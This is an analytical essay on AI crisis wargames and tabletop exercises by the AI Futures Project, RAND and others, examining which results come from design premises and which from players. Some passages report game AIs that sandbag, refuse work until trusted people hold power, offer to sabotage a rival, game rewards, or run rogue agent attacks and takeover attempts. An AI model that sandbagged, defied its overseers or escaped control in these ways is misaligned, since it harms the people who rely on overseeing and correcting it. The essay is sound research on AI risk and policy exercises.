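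The humans' easy win also depends on the technical premise that nobody can build superintelligence without large data centers. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, where inspectors at giant data centers would never see it. Others replied that most improvements in AI methods depend on large-scale computing, and that the plan also includes serious efforts to slow research on methods.

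To address the reader's objection, a facilitator could roll dice for such a discovery in every round of a pause. With a 5% chance each round, the chance of at least one discovery over 20 rounds is 64%. The worried American government could then lose control even if it negotiated just as skillfully.

### AIs that surprised the table

Designers can also change what the AI wants, but players don't always have aligned AIs help and misaligned ones attack. In one exercise, every AI was misaligned, yet the AIs refused to begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences they would create. The Chinese government, which was worried, had failed to negotiate a similar restraint.

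In another game, the Western powers had an aligned AI but didn't know it. Whenever they tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its best. This horrified its allies, who took it as a sign of misalignment. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

In a game based on *AI 2027*, the Trump administration had taken over an American AI company, and the company's AI refused to work on more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge. Because the race with China was still on, the AI offered to sabotage Chinese progress instead.

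A participant in that game doubted that it was realistic, because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of goals. It wanted to follow its developer's written specification, whose aims included a flourishing human future, and its main fault was a shortsighted tendency to game its rewards. An AI with worse goals might have had no principled objection to the company's new leaders, or might have faked one to gain power. The game shows that an AI with good intentions can still defy the people in charge, but it doesn't show whether real systems will start with intentions that good.

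The misaligned AIs' refusal to build successors also divided people who heard about it. One objection was that such an AI would face the same pressure as human developers, because a rival company's AI would go ahead if it held back. Training might also favor AIs with convenient beliefs, for example that today's alignment methods will work on the next system. Another person replied that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AIs would understand it better and might coordinate better. Someone else thought the refusal made sense only if alignment was close to impossible, since an AI slightly smarter than people might otherwise solve it and proceed.

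Even after the dice have settled an AI's goals, its behavior depends on how hard alignment is, how many rivals it has and whether the AIs can make credible agreements. How organizers assign roles also matters. In "Optimal China", one person played AIs with different instructions and often had them conflict. A different player could have had them all agree to stop, without the bargaining that real rivals would need.

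A reader of the participant's account expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because much of what an AI pursues comes from the instructions a user or company gives it, even when the underlying model is the same. Someone familiar with the game answered that computing power was too concentrated for most of those AIs to matter. The copies in OpenAI's data centers, which all worked toward the same goals, made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people.

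This is a reasonable way to keep a game manageable, but it is another premise that could affect the result. The public had access to the most advanced AIs during one phase of "Optimal China", which made little difference. The same person thought public access could have mattered if there had been a pause. A US-led game with many independent AIs might therefore be harder for the humans than the one they won easily.

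### A different subject, the same escalation

Some results have survived a large change of setting. Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it to test strategies for helping animals. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour session in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds.

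The new scenario opened in January 2029 under a Vance administration. China was introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Besides governments and AI companies, the roles now included meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, their funders and the media. After two rounds, the organizers announced that US companies had built AGI.

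Players did make new things happen. The United States banned cultivated meat in the opening round. Campaigns against the Chinese chicken system in Africa achieved little, because the meat was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. They had some success until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them.

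The overall course of events hardly changed. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, a pause agreement soon collapsed, and China stockpiled food to prepare for war. By the last turn the players seemed close to a third world war. According to Sentient Futures, every run ended in escalation between the United States and China.

This could mean that the rivalry outweighs players' other concerns. It also counts slightly against the idea that only people from AI safety circles produce such endings, since these players came from a different movement. But the redesign kept the premises most likely to cause escalation. AI still advanced quickly, AGI still arrived on the organizers' schedule, and two rival powers still had only a few rounds to react. The new briefing also gave Washington no reason to want a pause, and having such a reason seemed to be the premise that mattered most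 in the AI Futures games.

The organizers said that if they ran the game again, they would require more of the players' actions to be about animals and fewer to be about the AI race, which would serve their own purpose. To learn why the games escalate, they could instead remove AGI and keep everything else the same. If the United States and China still came close to war, the arrival of AGI could not be the cause.

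### Changing a forecast on paper

Writing a new scenario is an easier way to vary premises than gathering a dozen people for an afternoon game. The AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027* is the most explicit attempt to do this. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has close American competitors and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. Its author kept the date fixed because changing too many variables at once would make the analysis less clear.

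He also changed some smaller premises. Alignment is slightly easier, the US government responds somewhat more competently, and AI is better at persuading and manipulating people. Any of these could affect the ending, so we can't attribute what follows to the two main changes alone.

Elara-3, a rival company's AI, turns out to be aligned, which gives the United States a trustworthy system to use against Agent-4. The author explains this outcome partly by the number of companies at the frontier, since having more of them makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, and partly by his being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project. A more pessimistic writer could have started with the same three companies and had all of them fail at alignment.

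The ending's close resemblance to the original's is only weak evidence that the changed premises made no difference. In a note, the author says the deal that ends the crisis could plausibly have collapsed, followed by an attempted AI takeover and a world war. He found it hard to say which outcome was more likely, and chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model.

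The writer of a scenario also decides what every side does. A country joins a treaty whenever the plot requires it, and the writer may not notice how much the ending depends on that country's agreement. In "Optimal China", by contrast, a person played Brazil and could turn China down.

The author thinks the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 because it depends more on takeoff speed than on the date, and others could test this. The animal welfare game fits the claim, since moving the crisis to 2029 didn't prevent escalation, but nobody has reported two games that differ only in takeoff speed.

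### Premises that made no difference

The clearest null result comes from a military crisis game in which researchers assigned the premises at random. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the US President in a simulated 2026 confrontation near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well the weapon's crew was trained.

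Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. Later in the game, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The researchers then told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo, and this did change what the teams chose to do.

Random assignment makes this comparison much more trustworthy than one between sessions held on two separate afternoons, because differences in skill and temperament tend to average out across teams. The comparison could still miss moderate effects. With about 24 teams on each side, a simple test would usually detect a difference if 30% of teams chose an action on one side and 70% did on the other. If the shares were 40% and 60%, it would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

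The null result also covers only what players chose. In this game the President used the weapon whatever the teams advised, and it misfired every time, so its stated accuracy could not affect the outcome. In an AI crisis game, the odds of misalignment might decide the ending even if players ignored them just as completely. A weapon that misfires is also a much simpler problem than an AI with plans of its own. The experiment does support a modest expectation that players will respond more to what a rival government wants than to the technical details in their briefing.

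Few organizers could assemble 48 teams for an AI crisis game, so language models are a tempting substitute. In one simulated AI race, models play four leading AI companies, and its developers have run it dozens of times under different conditions. A breakthrough in alignment encouraged the companies to be more open, while partial nationalization encouraged them to hoard resources. Changing the scoring also had a large effect. The models bought computing power and invested when the score depended more on resources, but honesty and restraint earned more points when it depended more on alignment. No company finished with twice the runner-up's score in any run, though each run lasted only three turns, which left little time to build such a lead.

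But simulated players may not react to a changed premise as people do. Lamparth and colleagues also ran their military game with three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5's simulated teams changed their choices according to the crew's training, though the human teams had not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the human pattern for all three premises. However, the models' choices did not differ significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. If they don't, a simulated China told to be worried and competent might play much like any other China, and a hundred reruns of "Optimal China" would wrongly suggest that the premise made no difference.

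## What can an exercise show when the crisis is given in advance?

Players in RAND's Day After AGI exercises can't prevent the crisis, because it has already begun when the exercise starts. Nobody plays the AI or rolls dice to determine its values. The session ends with advice to the US President rather than victory or defeat, and RAND studies how the participants diagnosed the crisis and what they recommended. The designers still influence these results through the facts they supply, the options they offer and the questions they ask.

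### Starting with the disaster

The format is much older than the AI series. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises that RAND ran in the 1990s on attacks against information systems, using a format it had already applied to nuclear proliferation. Opening with a disaster saves time, since a two-hour session might otherwise end before anything went wrong. It also gives every group the same problem, which makes their advice easier to compare.

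The exercises provide no evidence about how likely the disaster is, because it is built into the scenario. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control". They explain that how this risk might arise is unclear, but that people often describe it as potentially very large. Uncontrolled AI agents therefore appeared in all four runs, and would have appeared whatever the participants thought of the idea. The scenario's dates, late 2025 to early 2026, have since passed without such an attack, but this doesn't count against the exercise because nobody offered it as a forecast.

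Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session and fewer than six sessions per scenario. The center that runs the series now reports hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

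Outside readers may still mistake a rehearsal for a prediction. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responded that news media tend to treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that serious people are worried enough to rehearse it. Lawson recalls a RAND exercise, published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

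One war can't show that the 1996 exercise was a waste, and 30 years of better defenses may be part of the reason the attacks achieved little. But anyone who read the scenario as a prediction of how Iran would fight was misled. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is valuable, and objects mainly to companies using frightening stories to win the policies they want from Congress.

### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

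The Robot Insurgency exercise opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. An expert briefs the participants and answers their questions. The participants then discuss who was responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

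By the second turn, the AI agents behind the attack have spread through machines around the world and begun taking control of factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

Fifty people took part in the four sessions, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven "principals", the most senior rank. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The makeup of the groups varied widely. One had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members.

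All four groups argued about who had carried out the attack, because the answer would change what they did about China. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilizing against it.

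Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

The more harm a government can prevent with measures that work against any attacker, the less it gains from identifying the attacker. Suppose China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible, and that the right response prevents 80% of the remaining harm while the wrong one prevents none. A government that has to guess prevents 40% on average, so identifying the attacker adds 40 percentage points. If measures that work against any attacker would prevent 60%, identifying the attacker adds only 20 points.

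The exercise can't measure how well a response would work, because the designers write both turns beforehand. A group that orders a sweeping shutdown in turn 1 still finds in turn 2 that the agents have spread worldwide. The sessions show that officials and analysts believe identifying the attacker is very important, but not how much harm it would prevent. Many participants feared that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues rightly attribute this pessimism to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario.

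### The briefing, the menu and the questions

Some of the participants' requests follow closely from the briefing. They wanted to better understand a rogue AI's psychology and motives, which is natural when the designers have made the AI silent. If the agents had issued demands, the participants might have asked for negotiators. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care after hearing that AI agents had spread through the world's digital infrastructure.

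The designers also shape the discussion by writing the courses of action that participants' fictional staffs present. The scenario already has the government considering military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed shutdowns. The groups added practical detail. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, noted that many of the robots might be imported, and suggested that off switches might have to be physically built in, because an attacker could compromise anything controlled by software.

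RAND's questions about missing information, capabilities and plans also shape the answers, since people who have just faced a disaster will nearly always name something they lacked. The published procedure doesn't set a budget, so a group can ask for better intelligence, backup power and secure communications without having to choose among them.

Changing the question can reveal drawbacks that participants might overlook when responding to a crisis. In two sessions, participants were asked to "backcast", or consider what people could have done before the attack. They discussed installing shutdown switches in a wide range of connected products, then raised concerns about security and civil rights. Switches that look essential during an attack would also let someone disable millions of machines when there is no attack.

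RAND's analysts also influence the results after play. Notetakers record both what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they need, and the analysts then decide which judgments mattered most. Some needs in the final list are therefore the analysts' inferences. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the later sessions, but it makes agreement among the groups less convincing. If the designers sharpened a question because one group had found it interesting, the next group's interest in it isn't independent confirmation.

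Differences between the groups can be more informative than their agreement, since all four had nearly the same briefing. In turn 2, every group recommended responses that required close coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group is reported to have pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the communication networks needed for this. An analyst could have worked that out from the briefing alone, but it is easy to miss, and the exercise was useful here because one group noticed it.

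Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group reached a consensus, so the scenario allowed different conclusions on this question.

### Which advice survives a different crisis?

RAND's other scenarios can show whether similar advice appears in a different crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs that began with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading US company said it had crossed a performance threshold representing AGI and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports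 on ten exercises with 119 participants. In that scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus had caused a pandemic, and states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons.

| Scenario | What participants had to judge | Prominent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Who attacked, and whether more attacks would follow | Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, resilient infrastructure, a response plan |
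| Two Moonshots | Whether claims about AGI were true, and how much being first would matter | Government capacity to assess AI, a framework for working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | Whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats, and whether to restrict models or pursue dangerous actors | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation |

In all three, participants wanted the government to find out faster what was happening. Recurrence of this kind makes a capability more attractive, because its value no longer depends on one premise:

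expected benefit = sum over crises of P(crisis) × harm avoided in that crisis

For example, suppose four different crises each have a 5% chance of happening. A capability that would prevent $100 billion of harm in any of them has an expected benefit of $20 billion. One that would prevent $200 billion of harm, but in only one of the four, has an expected benefit of $10 billion.

However, the scenarios are more alike than their plots suggest. In each, the designers gave officials an alarming development and left crucial facts about it uncertain. Participants in Two Moonshots had to judge unverified technical claims, so they wanted a way to verify them. The same organization ran all three with the same two-turn format and similar questions, and the reports share some authors. A scenario in which officials knew what the AI was doing but lacked the legal authority to stop it might produce a very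 different list.

The highest priority in Viral Uplift, early warning of outbreaks, is also predictable from its premise, since almost any exercise about a pandemic would lead people to recommend it. It is still worth adopting for reasons unrelated to the exercise, because early warning would also help against a natural virus. For the same reason, it depends less on assumptions about AI than most of the other recommendations.

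Two Moonshots gives the clearest evidence that a scenario doesn't fully determine the advice participants give. Participants who cared most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who cared more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that the recommendations depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

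The participants had the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, so the difference must have come largely from the beliefs they brought with them. The exercise helps show which policies follow from which beliefs, but not which beliefs are right. It also can't show how common each view is in government, because RAND chose whom to invite. If RAND had invited different people, the majority could have favored the other policy.

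The results of RAND's economic exercises need to be interpreted more cautiously. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. But the games assume that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so this warning largely repeats what the players had been told. Their view that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets is more informative because it draws on what they know about those programs.

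### An open rival in the second turn

In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

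The government could at least put pressure on a company. In turn 2 the designers removed this leverage by introducing an equally capable "open-weight" competitor with few safeguards. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Restricting access to FlowGPT would therefore no longer keep the same abilities from criminals.

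Making a change like this within one session has an advantage over comparing separate games. The same people respond to both versions, so differences in expertise or temperament between groups can't explain why the advice changed. It also helps identify which plans depend on a premise. Shamir and colleagues list better information from developers among the officials' priorities, and suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to obtain it. That leverage works on a company that wants the money, but it does little about a foreign competitor that has already published its model. Reviews of vulnerable infrastructure and practical warnings to the organizations most at risk are useful in both turns. Independent testing may even be easier in turn 2, because officials can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission.

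The designers built the loss of leverage into the scenario when they introduced the competitor, so it isn't a finding. The officials' responses to that loss could be a finding, but the order of the turns makes them hard to interpret. By turn 2 the officials have spent much of the session discussing FlowGPT. They have committed to positions in front of colleagues, learned about the subject and perhaps become more alarmed. The old crisis is also still going on when the new model appears, so the officials never respond to the new model in isolation.

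Suppose 20% of officials favor emergency powers in turn 1 and 60% do in turn 2. The open-weight model might explain the whole increase, or much of it might come from discussing the crisis for longer. To find out, organizers could give other groups a second turn in which the attacks through FlowGPT continue but no competitor appears. If support in those groups rises from 20% to 45%, the open-weight model accounts for about 15 of the 40 percentage points. Organizers could also present some groups with the open-weight model from the start, to see whether discussing FlowGPT first affects the advice.

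Robot Insurgency has the same problem more severely, because several things change between its turns. Participants learn who the attacker is, but also that the agents have spread worldwide and are seizing factories. In turn 2, every group wanted to cooperate with China and counterattack against the AI. The attacker's identity plausibly explains the wish to cooperate, since participants had said that a rogue AI would require cooperation. But the scale of the threat could explain the wish to counterattack just as well as the attacker's identity does.

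Nobody played China, so participants could recommend cooperation without anyone refusing it. The European exercises had a similar gap. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but all the officials in a session belonged to one cabinet. The slowness must therefore have come from the scenario, the facilitator or the officials' experience of diplomacy. Their experience would be useful, but it isn't a result of bargaining during the exercise.

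One observation from Europe is harder to attribute to the exercise's design. The officials had no agreed criteria for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. This describes what they did during the exercise, which is usually better evidence than what they said they would like to have. Their behavior still depended partly on the designers, who chose a wave of criminal attacks that could reasonably seem like either a routine problem or an emergency.

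### Is "build rapid AI analysis" a finding?

Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to study an unfamiliar AI quickly, with its own experts or in partnership with AI companies. This recommendation combines several claims with different kinds of support.

The designers withheld what the AI was and who controlled it, then asked about it, so it follows from the scenario that officials would want to know. The exercise did produce a modest finding, which is that the answer would change their decisions. The groups could have concluded that the same emergency measures were best whoever was responsible, but they didn't. The claim that the government lacks the ability to find out today rests on the participants' professional knowledge, including their observation that AI talent is concentrated in private companies. RAND could have learned this from interviews. Nothing in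 the exercise supports the claim that a new team of analysts could identify the attacker in time.

Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) give similar advice in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, another RAND study from outside the series. They recommend expanding the government's pool of AI experts and making critical infrastructure more resilient. Their agreement makes the advice more credible, but it also suggests that people could have reached it without a robot insurgency scenario.

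Smith and colleagues propose a more demanding test. In future runs, participants could start with the ability to analyze and attribute the attack quickly, or the scenario could include better-protected infrastructure. Some groups could have the new capability while others did not. If the groups that knew the attacker's identity still couldn't agree on a response, the capability would be less valuable than the original participants thought.

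The designers would still have to decide how well the capability worked. If an expert announces within ten minutes that a rogue AI is certainly responsible, the exercise leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A more realistic report might arrive late and give a 70% chance that a rogue AI is responsible. With the earlier illustrative figures, acting on that report would prevent 56% of the remaining harm on average (0.7 × 80%). Measures that work against any attacker would prevent 60%, so the government would do better to choose those, just as it would have without the report.

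## Which recurring results come from the rules, and which from the players?

Intelligence Rising is the easiest AI crisis game to audit because its designers published the patterns they kept seeing along with the related rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the patterns into 12 clusters and include the relevant game mechanic and an example of play with most entries. For each pattern, a reader can ask whether someone who knew the rules could have predicted it before play began.

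The patterns come partly from memory. The three facilitators each listed the storylines and behaviors they recalled, using the forms from 17 of the 43 games as a reminder, then grouped their lists with a fourth author who had not run any of the games. The forms had asked them to rank how prominent 11 themes were, including espionage, military threats and competition for research talent, so those themes were more likely to be recorded than ones not on the list. The published frequencies are words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", which are precise enough for judging where a pattern came from but not for saying which of two patterns was more common.

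| Recurring pattern | Rule or ruling involved | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lag behind companies | Companies' products create "concerns", and each government has two policy actions a turn | Rules |
| Several teams complete the most advanced AI on the final turn | Two-year turns with simultaneous results | Rules |
| Companies race | Victory conditions and the technology tree | Rules |
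| Teams spy on and deceive each other | Cyber power and secret actions | Both |
| Teams fight over computing power | A score for research capacity | Both |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions and a last turn | Both |
| Somebody breaks the treaty | A private question to each party | Both |
| Companies side with their own governments | Two states, each with its own companies | Players |
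| No team delays deployment over safety | Victory conditions, a last turn and a dice roll for safety | Players, with reservations |

### Slow governments and crowded finishes

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed governments to fall behind. Unless a government acts early in the game, companies race ahead and create problems that it then has to deal with. The designers based this premise partly on the long delays before governments regulated cars and social media. Those delays are evidence that regulators lag, but games built on this premise add very little further evidence.

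The rules produce the lag by limiting how much governments can do. Suppose companies' products create five concerns a turn and each policy action resolves one. Two governments with two actions each per turn can resolve four, so even if they cooperate perfectly, a four-turn game ends with four concerns unresolved. They would also have no actions left for trade, defense or diplomacy. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, global stability starts at seven out of ten and drops to two or three by turn four.

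Players also influence the results. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the most advanced AI. Others acted firmly on safety early in the game and then lost interest. The rules didn't require either mistake. But many government players struggled to think of inventive policies, and they may just have needed a list of options. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that drew on new research about governing advanced AI. They excluded games that used it from the published analysis, so the 43 games can't show whether better-equipped governments would have kept up.

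More than one team often completes the most advanced AI on the final turn, and this result comes even more from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize it as "winners take all" rather than "winner takes all". Each turn covers two years and the facilitator resolves everyone's research at once, so a company that finishes in January of the first year ties with a rival that finishes in November of the second.

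Suppose the leader is always nine months ahead and is equally likely to finish in any month of a 24-month turn. The two companies tie, finishing in the same turn, whenever the leader finishes in the first 15 months, which is 62.5% of the time (15/24). With six-month turns, they would never tie. Facilitators can also introduce a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which lets several teams attempt the last step at the same time. Players influence the result by publishing or stealing research, but a close finish in the game is weak evidence of how close a real one would be.

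It is less clear whether the rules or the players cause races between companies. When all research is public, companies almost always race, poaching each other's researchers and choosing projects that speed up later ones. The victory conditions encourage this, but players did much the same before the designers had formalized any. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all games of an earlier version, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous.

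But that version also pushed players toward research. Each turn, organizations allocated AI talent to research or products, so a team that wanted to slow down had to leave its main resource idle. Avin and colleagues noticed that players facing too many research options often chose at random, settled for one that seemed good enough or aimed for a distant technology. They attributed this partly to the game's mechanics. Players evidently race even without a formal score, but they might do so only in games where developing AI is the main thing to do.

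### Spies, chips and last-minute attacks

A team with a score for cyber power and permission to act in secret will probably spy on somebody, but players still decide whom to deceive and how. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. American companies acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies. The rules allowed both to take secret actions, so this difference must come from the players or the facilitators.

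Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up military power damaged stability less than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because military buildups are public, while teams can often build up cyber power privately. The designers decided which actions players could hide, so visibility is a premise of the game. But players also seemed to feel that cyberattacks violated fewer norms than military attacks, and the scoring did not require them to feel that way.

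The fights over computing power show how players' concerns can turn into premises. The designers first represented unequal research capacity through talent, because in 2019 the best researchers were gathering at a few laboratories. The score later covered researchers, data and computing power together. Chips became so contentious that the designers built a separate mechanism for them at a participant's request. Fights over chips had shown what players thought was worth fighting for, but after that change they also reflected what the designers had decided to count.

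The facilitators had more control over the consequences. They report that disruptions to chip supplies slow AI progress but don't stop it. This is a judgment about how much research depends on new chips, and players couldn't prove it wrong. A facilitator who thought AI companies could manage on their existing hardware would have made a blockade of Taiwan look pointless.

In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. Suppose winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and an attack gives the runner-up a 30% chance of winning. The attack is then worth 30 points on average, so the runner-up has good reason to try it, especially on the last turn, when no one can retaliate afterward. If a treaty guaranteed the loser a future worth 40 points, the runner-up would do better to accept defeat.

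The rules therefore explain much of the attacking, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. But the players' reasons are also informative. States often attacked leaders that had done strong safety work, so fear of an unsafe AI can't explain those attacks. The attackers feared that a rival's values would become permanent. The facilitators concluded that states need an agreement protecting each other's autonomy before anyone completes the most advanced AI. This useful proposal came from watching what frightened the players, although how afraid they were probably depended on how completely a state could be defeated in the game.

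The rules may also contribute to cheating on treaties. In the few games with an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be given the effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one party cheats. The players decide, but the question may suggest cheating to someone who had not considered it. With several parties, treaties can also fail often even if most people are honest. If each of four parties has an independent 25% chance of cheating, at least one cheats in 68% of treaties.

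### Alliances that nobody assigned

Players go beyond their instructions most clearly when they form national blocs. The people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually sit and plan their moves together, although the organizers present them as separate teams and don't tell them to cooperate. The people playing the US government likewise spend the early turns trying to win over the American companies.

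Four teams can split into two pairs in three ways, and only one puts each company with its own government. If players ignored nationality, these national blocs would form in about a third of games that split into pairs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count, but they describe national blocs as the normal pattern. In the earlier games, Avin and colleagues saw stable coalitions between governments and between the heads of rival AI laboratories, so other alliances were possible.

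Some of the contrast between the two blocs comes from the facilitator's rulings. When the US government tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator imposes extra checks, such as a test of domestic stability to represent opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power to represent lawsuits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list it as a recurring trend that full nationalization is acceptable in China but not in the West. The facilitators may be right about the two political systems, but they put this difference into the game.

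A result that comes from players can also be wrong about the world, because players bring their own assumptions. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. The players were mostly Americans and Europeans. The facilitators found that they were more comfortable in Western roles, but doubted that confidence made a portrayal accurate. The tight Chinese bloc may therefore reflect what Western players believe about China.

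This matters because the games changed the facilitators' views. They saw players portray China as at least as diligent about AI safety as the United States, and more predictable. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning an AI race if Western states kept their autonomy. Part of their argument, that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe, doesn't depend on the games. But their expectation that a Chinese victory would be relatively safe rests partly on how Europeans and Americans played China.

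American presidents are hard to portray as well. Under the rules, the facilitator uses dice to decide an election every second turn. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. But the facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other. They interpret the wide variation in portrayals of Republican presidents as further evidence that US political stability is critical, but it could just mean that players were unsure how to play the role.

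### No team waits

In the observed games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that option in almost all games. Many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk, and in their roles as company executives they had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

Chance is unlikely to explain why no team delayed. If one team in ten were inclined to wait, the probability of seeing no delay in 40 independent games would be about 1.5%. The incomplete records are also less of a problem here than elsewhere, because a facilitator would probably remember the only team that ever waited. It is harder to determine whether the rules gave players any reason to wait.

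Suppose that a team values winning at 1, an ordinary defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −L. Its AI has a probability p of being safe, and this is the last turn. If no rival is about to deploy, then:

value of deploying = p − (1 − p) × L

Waiting is worth zero, because there is no later turn in which to win. The team should therefore deploy whenever p is greater than L / (1 + L). If it considers a catastrophe only as bad as a defeat, L is zero, and it should deploy however dangerous the AI is. If L is 1, it should deploy when the AI is more than 50% likely to be safe, and if L is 9, when the AI is more than 90% likely to be safe. Unlike a player, a real executive could die in the catastrophe and would presumably have a very high L.

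The last turn matters as much as the score. Suppose one more turn of safety research would raise the chance of a safe AI from 60% to 80%. Even a player who cares only about winning should wait if the team is more than 75% likely to keep its lead, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. On the last turn, there is no chance of winning later, so that player has no reason to wait. A rival that is about to deploy also makes waiting less attractive, because its AI could ruin the ending anyway.

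Players may also deploy because they want to know what happens. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios, and the roll for safety is its climax. A team that delays makes the ending duller for everyone. Real companies don't face quite the same pressure, though they do have investors and employees who have waited years for a product.

Together, the score, the last turn and the absence of real consequences could produce the result on their own, but they don't fully explain why it was unanimous. People often depart from the best strategy in a game, and these players had unusual reasons to. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. One might expect at least a few to delay on principle, or to make a point in the debrief. The facilitator explicitly offered that option, so the players can't simply have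 overlooked it.

The players' instructions may have held them back. Avin and colleagues told players in the earlier games to pursue the goals of their roles, within realistic limits. A safety researcher who plays a chief executive may deploy a dangerous AI because that is what the researcher expects a chief executive to do. The result would then come from the players, as the national blocs did, but it would reflect what they think of AI companies more than their own willingness to take risks.

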